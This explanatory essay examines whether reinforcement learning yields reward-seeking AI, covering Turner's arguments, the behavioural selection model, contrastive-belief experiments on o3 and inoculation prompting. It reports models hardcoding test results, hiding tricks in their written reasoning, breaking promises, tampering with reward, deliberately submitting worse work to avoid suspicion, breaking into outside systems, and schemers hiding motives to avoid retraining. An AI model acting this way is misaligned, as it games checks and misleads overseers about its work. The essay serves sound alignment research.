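Suppose a trainer presses a button to give reward whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network was dealing with rubbish and bins just before each press, so training strengthens routines such as "if there is rubbish in front of me, grasp it". The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to do so again. Turner asks why it would want that when training has so far strengthened only its routines for clearing up rubbish. A robot intelligent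 enough to foresee the effect might even avoid the button, because pressing it would make the robot worse at the task it now cares about.

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. He argues that the mathematics of reinforcement learning doesn't make every trained agent a reward optimiser by definition, though he doesn't deny that training could produce one. He also argues that a reward function is better understood as a schedule for shaping the agent than as a statement of how good each outcome is. Potential-based shaping fits this view, since a designer who adds a bonus for approaching the shelf usually doesn't think being near the shelf is good in itself.

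Turner argues that training favours agents that want anything that reliably comes with reward, such as a red surface when the shelf is always red, as much as it favours agents that want reward itself. Turner is replying to the objection that training keeps whatever earns the most reward, so it should favour agents that want reward. Evolution selected people for the number of their descendants, but most people care more about food, friends and love.

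This reply works as long as doing the task always earns the most reward. Critics pointed out that when it doesn't, training favours a policy of doing whatever will be rewarded over a policy of doing the task. For example, a cleaning robot that wants reward will sweep rubbish under a rug if the trainer can't see under it, while a robot that wants a clean room will not. This objection is serious because learned reward models often make mistakes. But it only shows that training selects against wanting a clean room, since a robot with a crude habit of getting rubbish out of sight would do just as well as one that thinks about reward.

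### The trainer's smile

Turner also asked other researchers about a scenario resembling Hibbard's proposal. A trainer watches a highly capable learning agent through a webcam and presses the reward button whenever the agent's activities make the trainer smile. The agent eventually becomes generally intelligent, and the question is what it wants.

Hibbard would have hard-wired his machine to recognise happiness and value it. Here the smile only determines when an update happens, and the agent doesn't know about the webcam at first. Turner said he didn't know what would result, and that something would probably go wrong. He expected the agent to develop a collection of motives triggered by different situations, such as telling a joke when a person is near, rather than a single desire for smiles or reward.

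John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that training also favours compactness. A policy that needs particular values for fewer parameters leaves the others free to vary, so more settings of the network produce it and training is more likely to find one of them. For example, if each parameter were an on-off switch, a policy that fixed 20 fewer switches would have about a million times as many settings. A general problem-solver with a few simple goals needs fewer parameters than a separate rule for every situation, and it can handle new problems, so Wentworth thought that Turner's spread of motives could probably be ruled out. But some other compact goal might match reward almost perfectly in training, so he didn't conclude that the agent would want smiles or button presses.

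Turner wasn't persuaded, and the evidence from small agents doesn't settle the disagreement. "Run right" is compact, and Brown and Young's agents had fairly consistent preferences, which supports Wentworth's argument. But those preferences mixed shapes, colours and leftovers from an earlier task, which looks more like Turner's collection than a single goal. Neither set of agents had to solve the wide range of problems that Wentworth's argument relies on. Gradient training also adjusts a single network instead of choosing at random among all the settings that work, so it may never reach the most compact policy.

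Under both answers, Yudkowsky's tiny smiley faces are one of many possible outcomes. He assumed a machine that searches for high scores, whereas the smile question is whether training would produce such a machine.

### Agents that plan for reward

Turner limited his argument to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy without giving it a model of the world to plan with. Other agents use predicted reward to choose their actions. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, searched through possible continuations and, during this search, chose the move

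$$a = \arg\max_a \big(Q(s,a) + u(s,a)\big)$$

where $Q$ is the estimated chance of winning after the move and $u$ is a bonus for trying moves it has explored less. Delete the estimate of future reward and, unlike *PAKT*'s trained robot without its success classifier, the program would play differently. Best-of-n sampling also needs its reward model to choose an answer.

A policy-gradient method can also produce an agent that tracks reward. Suppose a machine has two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and a simple network learns to pull the left one. If the reward moves to the right lever after training has stopped, the network will keep pulling the left lever forever. Suppose instead that a network with a memory receives its past rewards as input, and the levers are switched from time to time during training. After a switch, this network may pull the wrong lever about five times and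 then change to the other, without any change to its parameters. The training algorithm is the same, but this network has been rewarded for working out which lever gives the reward.

This may explain why the agent that followed the false expert ignored its negative reward. The expert it followed in training had always been right, so the agent had never gained anything by reacting to negative reward. A policy's response to reward depends on the algorithm and on whether responding to reward helped in training.

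Even a planner needn't want the reward signal itself. AlphaGo's search considered moves on the board, and no move changes what counts as a win. AlphaGo is closer to the current-RF agents that Everitt and colleagues analysed, which score every future with a fixed reward function. For an agent to tamper with its reward, its model of the world has to include the mechanism that delivers the reward, and its plans have to aim at that mechanism's output. So the objection from planners doesn't show that capable agents will generally seize control of their reward signal. It refutes the claim that no trained agent optimises reward, which Turner hadn't made.

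### What language models changed

By 2025, language models were often cheating on programming tasks, for instance by writing the expected test results into their code. Many people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. He answered that the term "reward hacking" covers both meeting a task's specification in an unintended way, as these models did, and raising the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function. His argument had concerned only the second.

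Turner still holds that reward isn't by definition what a trained agent pursues, and that realistic reward functions don't represent goals. He still predicts, though less confidently than in 2022, that ordinary reinforcement learning won't by itself produce systems whose main aim is the reward signal.

One of Turner's earlier arguments, which he no longer endorses, was about timing. Reward can strengthen thoughts about reward only if the agent already has them, and a robot that starts with no knowledge would learn to care about rubbish long before it knew what reinforcement learning was. A language model, however, has read about reward, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. The thought "what would the grader like here?" can occur in its first attempts, and training can strengthen it if it leads to a higher score.

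He gives two more reasons why reward optimisation now seems more likely to him than it once did. Language models may have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems always chase reward, and may act on it once they see themselves as clever AI systems. It also now looks easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

Turner has said his prediction would be proved wrong if ordinary reinforcement learning produced a system that tries to influence its reward signal and, in a variety of settings, chooses a higher signal over a finished task more than 70 per cent of the time. The system would have to do this without instructions or examples that encourage it.

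A model could fall well short of that demanding standard and still be *reward-seeking*, meaning that it acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against what users or developers want. A model that guesses that the grader only checks the visible tests, and writes its code just to pass them, is reward-seeking even if it would never tamper with the reward function. Turner's prediction could therefore come true even if reward-seeking models were common.

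### Different motives, the same training record

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have proposed the *behavioural selection model* to organise these possibilities. It treats a motive as a possible cause of its own survival. A motive leads to actions, which lead to results such as passed tests, which lead to reward. The reward leads to an update that strengthens the motive, giving it more influence on what the AI does after deployment. That influence has further consequences, such as long-term power. To predict which motives an AI will have, we ask which motives would lead to actions that get those motives selected.

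Suppose a programming task includes a faulty test that rejects the correct answer, and the model can pass only by writing the expected output into its code. At least four kinds of motive would lead it to do so:

| Motive | What the AI aims at | Why it cheats on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of habits | Various things that usually earn reward | It is used to making tests pass |
| Reward-seeking | Reward in the current episode | It expects a higher score |
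| Influence-seeking | Keeping its influence on the AI's behaviour | A low score would weaken that influence |
| Scheming | Something it can get later, such as power | It has to keep its influence until then |

All four produce the same training record, so we can't tell them apart by their reward. An AI that only wants to write correct code would fail this test, but it would do as well as the others wherever the grader is right.

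Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* counts the second and third motives as kinds of fitness-seeking. *Fitness-seekers* aim at being selected, or at something that leads almost directly to it, and their aims can differ. In basic policy-gradient training, an action is reinforced in proportion to the discounted return that follows it, not the total reward of the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 2 ten steps later counts as about 0.7, less than an immediate reward of 1. Training would therefore favour an agent that seeks the return on each action, and takes the 1, over an agent that seeks the total reward and waits for the 2. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, as is common for language models, both agents behave identically.

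Wentworth's argument from compactness gives some support to the idea that training would produce either a fitness-seeker or a schemer, since each has a single goal that applies everywhere. But a schemer also has to reason that seeking reward now will serve its real goal later. Redwood Research suggests that the part of this reasoning that never affects behaviour in training may disappear, which would leave a fitness-seeker. This is plausible, but it is a guess about the inductive bias of networks, which nobody understands well. As with the coin, we can't tell from the training record which motive the agent learned.

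The differences matter once the AI has options that it didn't have in training. A mixture of habits is unlikely to turn into an ambitious plan, because each habit is tied to familiar circumstances. A reward-seeker may take control of its reward as soon as it can, even if the developers will notice afterwards, because it cares only about the current episode. An influence-seeker would give up that reward to avoid being retrained. If developers notice reward-seeking and train against it, they may therefore end up with an influence-seeker or a schemer, which is harder to detect. (Experiments that try to distinguish such motives are a separate subject.)

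Mallen acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection. An AI that thinks about its own motives may revise them for reasons unrelated to past reward, and he says this might be the main cause of what AI systems want. He also expects AI systems to influence one another's motives after deployment, much as culture has shaped human motives that natural selection alone doesn't explain. The model is probably most useful for systems that seldom reflect on their motives or influence one another's.

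### When would reward-seeking win?

*Physics of RL*, a post from 2026, turns part of this into mathematics. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it doesn't. If $p$ is the share of the first kind, and $R$ and $L$ are the average rewards of the two kinds, the expected reward is

$$J = pR + (1-p)L$$

Training raises $p$ as long as $R$ is greater than $L$. The model also gets better at both approaches, and it improves faster at the one it uses more. If 99 per cent of its attempts don't involve reasoning about reward, $L$ may catch up with $R$ before $p$ has grown much, and the model then ends up good at the task without becoming a reward-seeker.

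Training on more kinds of task can change the result. The habit of asking what the grader wants may carry over between programming, essays and mathematics, while skill at each task may not. If so, every task strengthens the habit, but each skill improves only through its own task.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Let $p = \sigma(z)$, as for the robot that either lifted the cup or pushed it. The average policy-gradient update to $z$ is proportional to $p(1-p)(R-L)$, which is tiny when $p$ is tiny because the model rarely tries the approach. Suppose $R - L$ averages 0.2 for 50 units of training time, after which the specific skill has caught up. On a single task, $p$ rises only from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. If 11 tasks all strengthen the same habit, $p$ passes 50 per cent. If $p$ starts at 0.1 per cent, it takes about 100 tasks to pass 50 per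 cent.

The simulations in *Physics of RL*, which also let tasks differ, showed the same kind of relationship. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more diverse training had to be for it to take over. Plotting the required diversity against the initial frequency of reward-seeking gave a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales. Reward-seeking could also take over without any initial advantage if the model got better at it quickly enough.

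These results depend on the assumptions that reward-seeking is useful on average and that it carries over to new tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. The model also assumes, unrealistically, that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeker at the same task. The mathematics isn't specific to reward, so diverse training could also favour other habits that carry over between tasks, such as checking one's work. *Physics of RL* proposes testing the theory on small language models by setting how often they reason about reward at the start and then varying the number of tasks.

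In another toy model, from *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, strategies that a model happens to try early get reinforced and so become more common, and the reward may not determine which kind of reasoning the model ends up using. What a language model learned before reinforcement learning could therefore matter as much as the reward. There is some evidence that reward-seeking grows during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 increasingly favoured graders' preferences as its reinforcement learning went on, although this doesn't show whether the diversity of its tasks was the cause.

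## How can an agent's motives be measured separately from its rewarded behaviour?

A language model that tries to do what its users want and one that tries to please its grader can behave the same way during training. To tell them apart, researchers need situations where the two motives lead to different actions and that the model doesn't recognise as tests.

### Why actions and explanations aren't enough

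Occasionally, a model's reasoning and answer openly show a conflict between the user's request and the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's o3 saved late in its reinforcement learning. A user asked it for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. The researchers hand-picked this example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

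Most cheating is more ambiguous evidence of motive. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty tests, and the models cheated in 23.6 per cent of runs. When they also had a written rule against cheating and a tool for reporting faulty tests, the rate fell to 5.3 per cent, and six of the eight stopped cheating altogether, while the models solved about as many problems as before. Some models may therefore have cheated only because they had no better option. But a reward-seeking model might also stop cheating, because the rule suggests what the grader will reward.

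A model can also cheat by imitation. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, showed various models ten submissions from a model that had learned to trick its tests. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 85 per cent of its own submissions, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 per cent. The same action can evidently come from a habit reinforced by training or from examples in the prompt.

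Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning doesn't settle what motivates them. "To get a higher reward, I should do X" could be a loose way of talking about doing well, or a phrase learned from texts about AI. It could also reflect a real preference for reward, or a plan to use reward as a step towards some other goal. Written reasoning may hide or misdescribe what the model is doing. Hu and colleagues trained four fairly small models on programming tasks with a test program that could be fooled, and all four learned to fool it. The written reasoning concealed the trick or presented it as legitimate in about 30 per cent of cases for two of the models, and in nearly all cases for the other two. In a related experiment, one model could still correctly identify the tricks as reward hacking, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward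 hacking.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The obvious experiment, telling a model in its prompt that the grader prefers one thing and the user another, often fails with capable models. In one example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the paper on the o3 research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a model decided to side with the user because it thought graders would reward that. In another, GPT-5.5 treated the stated conflict as a test.

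The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through training. They used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which continues a model's training on invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat some claim as true. The full procedure has three steps:

1. Generate documents about a world in which the grader prefers one style of programming and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. Generate a second set with the preferences swapped.
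2. Train one copy of the model on each set.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning the preferences, and compare how often they use each style.

Let $f$ be one of the two styles and $R$ the share of answers that use it. If $G$ is the grader and $D$ the other party, the gap is

$$R(G_f,\, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f},\, D_f)$$

where $G_f$ means that the documents describe a grader that prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ that they describe the other party as preferring the alternative. If the first copy uses $f$ in 70 per cent of its answers and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would favour the other party.

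The documents include an opposing party because a model's belief about what one party wants can affect its belief about what another wants. In early trials the documents described only one party's preference, and the researchers couldn't tell from the results whom a model was trying to please. For example, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then had it read about an invented European law on programming style. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, so it adopted the style. Likewise, a model that wants to help users might copy the grader's preference because it assumes that users share it. It doesn't have that reason if the documents describe users as wanting the opposite.

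The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, never how AI models behave, because a model might imitate any behaviour they described. The styles, such as single or double quotation marks, are deliberately unimportant. Each copy trained on roughly 9,000 documents.

To combine results from different tasks, the researchers replaced each rate $R$ with its log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, before subtracting. Otherwise, styles that are nearly always or nearly never used would hardly count. Rises from 1 to 5 per cent and from 50 to 54 per cent are both four percentage points, but the first makes the odds about five times as high, while the second increases them by only 17 per cent.

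### What happened to o3

The researchers applied the method to four *checkpoints*, copies of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that focused on its abilities. They tested every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the invented European law. The average gap in the grader's favour across 14 programming evaluations grew between the early and late checkpoints in all three pairings that included the grader. The gap changed comparatively little in the other three pairings.

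The second result matters because later checkpoints might just be better at absorbing documents. If that fully explained the increase, the other gaps should have changed more. The researchers also examined several other explanations, such as longer reasoning, but none adequately accounted for the increase. The increase was strong on short programming problems and on a task about keeping promises, but weaker and more mixed on two of the other main evaluations.

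They then replaced the programming styles with a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a tool it needs to finish the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing and a leadership that wants honesty, and the other described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

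| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the higher rate before it trained on any documents. Training a copy to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore changed little. A second copy, trained to believe that the grader rewards honesty, kept its promise in most cases, even though the same documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the task finished. A safety test that found this second copy honest would be correct about its behaviour, but that honesty depended on the copy's belief about the grader. The checkpoints differed similarly in an evaluation that pressures the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

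### Does the gap measure what it should?

To check the method, the researchers trained separate versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the largest gaps matched whom each version was trained to please. The version trained to please users was an exception on the other three evaluations, where it leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, since the original model favoured the grader and this version had moved away from that preference. That is plausible, but it means a small gap in the grader's favour can appear in a model trained to please users.

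A better test used two models that Redwood Research had independently trained to cheat on programming tasks. The average gap for one programming style was 86 percentage points in the version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to cheat, compared with 33 in the original. In Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, learning to cheat raised the gap from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned. A narrow habit of altering test files would not explain why a model changes its loops when it reads about which loops a grader prefers, so the larger gaps suggest that training had taught something broader.

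Redwood Research had also formed the impression that Kimi K2.5 was less prone to reward-seeking, which fits its smaller gap. But the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, and might have been less relevant to a model from another company.

There are important limits:

- The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't describe the model OpenAI released.
- All four checkpoints came from one training run, and most of the tasks were short.
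- Models often failed to recall the documents during harder tasks. A gap of zero could therefore mean that a model ignores the grader or that the documents didn't work.
- Training on documents creates a new model, which may differ from the original in other ways than the intended belief.
- More capable models might notice that their beliefs have been altered and hide their preferences.

A large gap also doesn't show why the model follows the grader. Under the behavioural selection model, it is evidence against a mixture of habits unconnected to the grader, but reward-seekers, influence-seekers and schemers could all adjust to what they believe the grader prefers. These three would behave differently from one another once the grader could no longer affect them, but these experiments didn't test that.

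### Does a rewarded agent know the state?

An agent that pursues a target state must somehow track whether that state has been reached. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) measures this knowledge separately from reward. The agents act in a *finite automaton*, a simple machine that moves between a few states as it reads symbols.

Suppose the symbols are 0 and 1, and the hidden state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of picking the symbol, and otherwise the symbol is random. The agent sees every symbol but isn't told the state. It gets a reward of 1 at the end if the number of 1s is even.

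Because the automaton is known, Allchin can calculate the best possible result. If $V(q,r)$ is the chance of success from state $q$ with $r$ steps left, $c$ the chance that the agent controls a step, and $\delta(q,a)$ the state that follows when the machine reads symbol $a$, then

$$V(q,r) = c\,\max_a V(\delta(q,a),\,r-1) + (1-c)\,\mathbb{E}_a\, V(\delta(q,a),\,r-1)$$

In the example, a perfect player succeeds whenever it controls the last symbol and half of the time otherwise, for an overall success rate of 75 per cent. Random play succeeds 50 per cent of the time, or two thirds as often. To do better than random, the agent has to know whether the count is even or odd when it picks the last symbol.

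Allchin then trains a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to read the true state from the agent's internal activations. He also trains the same kind of network directly to predict the state, which it does perfectly. An agent that doesn't encode the state has therefore failed to learn something its network could represent.

Two agents earned poor rewards for different reasons. One had to end on the sequence 1000 and got only 41 per cent of the best possible reward, although the probe was 62 percentage points better than always guessing the most common state. The other had to produce a valid product-code checksum and got about 18 per cent, and the probe was only 3 points better than the same baseline. An engineer who saw only the rewards might give both agents the same extra training, although the first has learned the state and needs better control, while the second still needs to learn the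 state.

The opposite failure, in which agents earn high rewards through shortcuts without knowing the state, was rare in 153 randomly generated automata. Agents failed to learn the state adequately in 106 of them, but reached 85 per cent of the best possible reward in only 2 of those 106.

Agents failed to learn the state in 86 of 103 *permutation automata*, compared with 20 of the other 50 automata. In a permutation automaton, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state, so an agent can't forget anything about the past without losing track of the state. Tracking whether a count is odd or even is an example, but tracking only the last symbol isn't, because each new symbol erases the past. Potential-based shaping helped in the odd-or-even task. When the potential was the best achievable value, agents learned the state about as well as agents given an extra training signal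 for predicting it.

A probe may find a state that the agent doesn't use, let alone want. Allchin tested whether agents used the state by editing their activations as if the machine were in a different one. In agents with the extra training signal, this produced the expected change of action in 32 to 68 per cent of cases, compared with at most 21 per cent for a random edit of the same size. In agents trained to end on 101 by reward alone, the figure ranged from 4 to 47 per cent, and two of the five agents reacted no more than they did to random edits. These were small networks in artificial tasks, and a preliminary version of the experiment with language models found no case of high reward without knowledge of the state.

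### Correct answers, worse habits

Training can also change a model's dispositions through the way it arrives at its answers. In August 2025, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, made a model cheat more by training it only on honest solutions. (TurnTrout is Alex Turner's user name.)

Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. They used a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's request, to urge the model to pass the tests even if this meant writing special code for the faulty one. The model cheated in 28 per cent of its answers. The researchers removed these answers and checked the rest by hand, which left 146 honest solutions. They then trained the model on these solutions without the system prompt.

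The trained model cheated more than the original on new problems of the same kind. A model trained on the same honest solutions with the system prompt left in cheated less. The final answers were identical and correct, so a perfect grader of answers would have given both sets full marks.

The reasoning before the answers seems to explain this result. Half of it mentioned the tests, and 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them. Without the system prompt, the model learned to think about the tests although nobody had told it to. This agrees with Turner's view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. The test problems here were of the same kind as the training problems, unlike in CoinRun.

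Readers of the post raised fair objections. The solutions came from a model that had just been urged to cheat, so its reasoning might be contaminated even where it looks innocent. Nobody had trained a model on the answers without the reasoning, which would help to show whether the reasoning is responsible for the effect. One reader pointed out that reinforcing written reasoning is different from reinforcing the internal computation that produced it, since the trained model may produce the same words through a different computation.

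The effect also depended on the model. The same data made GPT-4o cheat more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot, cheated less. Every model still cheated more than it did after training with the system prompt left in. The researchers doubt that this mechanism explains cheating in today's leading models, but their result refutes the idea that correct labels are enough to prevent cheating.

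### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Rewarding a model for cheating may do damage well beyond the task. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), using the kind of reinforcement learning that produces commercial models. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also behaved worse in unrelated situations. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment* because nobody rewarded the other bad behaviour.

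Hu and colleagues followed much of the same set-up with their four open-weight models. Cheating emerged in all of them, even when the instructions during reinforcement learning didn't mention it. Instructions that prohibited cheating delayed and reduced it but didn't prevent it. This supports the claim that models can turn ordinary knowledge about testing software into cheating, but they were studying how cheating spreads between agents, so their results are weaker evidence about misalignment in general.

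Anthropic also tested a remedy called *inoculation prompting*. During training, the prompt asks for or permits the behaviour that developers don't want, and they remove this request or permission after training. In one version, the prompt asks the model to cheat whenever it can because this will help the developers find faults in their tests. The grader still rewards the same cheating, but the model can now cheat because it was asked to, so training is less likely to teach it to cheat unasked. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the effect as moving the triggers for bad behaviour outside the situations that the model will normally meet.

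This is almost the reverse of the experiment with perfect labels, in which the researchers removed a bad instruction before training and the model learned to think about cheating without being told to. Here, developers add a bad instruction, and the model learns to cheat mainly when given one.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives a clean demonstration using arithmetic puzzles that a model can either solve or cheat on by tampering with the program that checks its answer. Two Qwen models trained with an inoculation prompt cheated nearly 100 per cent of the time during training, but hardly at all once the prompt was removed. Prevention matters because models in the same environment could learn to cheat from fine-tuning data in which as little as 1 per cent of the examples contained cheating.

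### What inoculation leaves behind

Bad behaviour can remain in a model even when ordinary prompts don't elicit it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models that were trained to write insecure code under a prompt that described them as malicious and evil. They showed no broader misalignment with no prompt, or with an ordinary one about being helpful and honest. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought out the misalignment, and a prompt saying that the model writes secure code also did so to some degree.

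*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reviews later research that found further problems of this kind. Inoculation only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and sentences that resemble the training prompt can trigger misalignment even if they mean the opposite. Part of the benefit may also be unrelated to permission to misbehave. If any fixed sentence accompanies all the training examples, the model may associate what it learns with that sentence and show less of it when the sentence is removed. To measure the effect of permission, researchers would have to compare an inoculation prompt with an irrelevant one.

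*Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns more generally that common countermeasures can hide misalignment behind such triggers. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the triggers by leaving part of the training data clean. Another idea is to teach the model through synthetic documents, but *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that this failed to protect models from misalignment caused by reward hacking. That result also suggests some caution about the o3 experiments, which used the same kind of training to change beliefs. The two uses differ, though, because the o3 researchers could see directly that the documents had changed the model's behaviour, whereas a protective belief has to hold up while reinforcement learning rewards the model for cheating.

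Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The technique may well be worth using to reduce harm. But a developer who tests an inoculated model only with ordinary prompts will learn little about the dispositions that other prompts could bring out.

### From noticing the grader to tampering with it

Reward tampering would be stronger evidence of a motive to get reward, because an agent that changes its own reward function gains nothing but reward by doing so. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks it could game, to test whether it would then alter its own reward function. Turner counts 8 cases in 33,000 trials, and he regards this low rate as support for his prediction that models won't care much about the reward signal itself.

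The result is from an old model, and a low rate is less reassuring in training than in use, because training would reward each success. At that rate, a run with a million such opportunities would contain about 240 successes. Still, the result is evidence that learning to game tasks doesn't automatically turn into a general drive to seize the reward.

More recent evidence mostly concerns *grader awareness*, which means that a model represents the presence of a grader or what it checks. Anthropic publishes such findings in its system cards, reports on the abilities and risks of its models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* summarises several from 2026:

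- Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check, and adapted their answers. A monitor of the model's activations also found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.
- Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers in one task. It then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious.
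- Claude Fable 5 represented environments that were easy to exploit differently from those that weren't, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

Mythos Preview showed concern about detection, but it gave up part of its score to avoid suspicion, which fits badly with a simple desire for the highest score. An AI that wants to avoid retraining might do the same. The finding about Fable 5 is the most informative of the three because it comes from an intervention, which showed that the model's representation of the grader was helping it earn reward. But a student who studies how an exam is marked will get better marks whether or not marks are what the student cares about most. Højmark and colleagues therefore describe the findings about Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 as evidence of grader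 awareness rather than direct measurements of reward-seeking.

The most serious incident so far is also hard to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning and concluded that they seemed motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less by a wish to steal the answers.

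That sounds like reward-seeking, but some of the agents' tasks were impossible as configured. Gomez reports that the 22 per cent of tasks that no model had previously solved accounted for 93 per cent of what the agents discussed on a channel they had improvised. An agent might study the scorer because it wants a high score, or because it can't work out why a task keeps failing. METR's conclusion also relies partly on the agents' own reasoning, which has the same problems as other stated motives. Studying a scorer isn't the same as altering it, so the finding doesn't meet Turner's criterion for a model that puts its reward signal ahead of the task.

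OpenAI has proposed rewarding agents during training for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely. This could prevent similar incidents, but a reward-seeking agent would also learn to report broken tasks, as long as it expected credit. To investigate the motive, researchers could give the same agents impossible tasks and a way to report them, and use contrastive training to vary whether the agents believe the grader rewards such reports.

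## How do animals connect recognising a state with wanting it?

An animal can recognise the same thing on two occasions but want it on only one. For example, food attracts a hungry rat more than a full one. But a rat that has eaten while hungry may simply remember that food was good in that state, so a better test uses a need the animal has never had before. Salt deficiency is such a need for laboratory rats, which normally never run short of salt.

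### The lever and the salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) fitted each of 12 rats with a small tube that delivered liquid into the mouth. Each time a metal lever came out of the wall with a particular sound, a solution about three times as salty as seawater then flowed into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes stayed pressed against the far wall.

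After at least 50 of these pairings, Robinson and Berridge gave the rats injections that imitate the body's signals of sodium deficiency. The next day they showed the rats the levers without delivering any liquid. The rats had only ever found the salt solution disgusting, yet the first time the salt lever appeared, they went up to it, sniffed it and gnawed it within a few seconds. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day.

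Their behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the deficiency hadn't just made them restless or more attracted to levers in general. Towards the end of the salt lever's appearances, more than 80 per cent of the rats licked their paws or stuck out their tongues, as rats do when they taste something pleasant. Robinson and Berridge delivered the salt again only after observing this behaviour. The rats then showed about 40 times as many signs of pleasure as on any earlier day, but tasting the salt didn't make the salt lever any more attractive. After several days with free access to salt, the rats partly returned to avoiding the lever, although they hadn't tasted the very strong solution again.

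Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that practice with the sugar lever may have helped the rats treat a piece of metal as attractive. But that practice can't explain why only their response to the salt lever changed.

### Why a stored value isn't enough

Suppose a rat stores one number for each lever, as a simple reinforcement learner does. The salt is worth −1 to a healthy rat and +1 to a deficient one, and each taste moves the stored number a fifth of the way towards the latest reward. After 50 pairings the number is practically −1. The injections don't change it, because the rat gets no new reward overnight. The number would become positive only after the deficient rat's fourth taste, but the real rats approached the lever before they had tasted the salt in that state. Storing a separate number for each state of the body wouldn't help, since the number for "deficient" would still be blank.

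The rats must therefore have remembered that the lever predicted a salty taste, and worked out that taste's value again when they saw the lever. This agrees with an idea that *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) traces to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that a learned cue interacts with the body's current state to produce motivation, much as water is more pleasant to someone who is thirsty.

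Robinson and Berridge use a formula for this from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). In one version, the current pull of a cue is

$$\tilde V(s_t) = (r_t + \ln \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

where $r_t$ is the learned reward and $\kappa$ represents the current state of the brain and body. If the state is the same as in training, $\kappa$ is 1 and the learned value stays as it was. With a learned reward of −2 and nothing further to come, a $\kappa$ of 150 turns the pull from −2 to about +3. The logarithm matters because multiplying −2 by a positive number could never make it positive. But the formula doesn't specify which cues $\kappa$ applies to. If it applied to every lever, the sugar lever and the third lever would have become more attractive too, so the rat's memory of the salty taste has to do part of the work.

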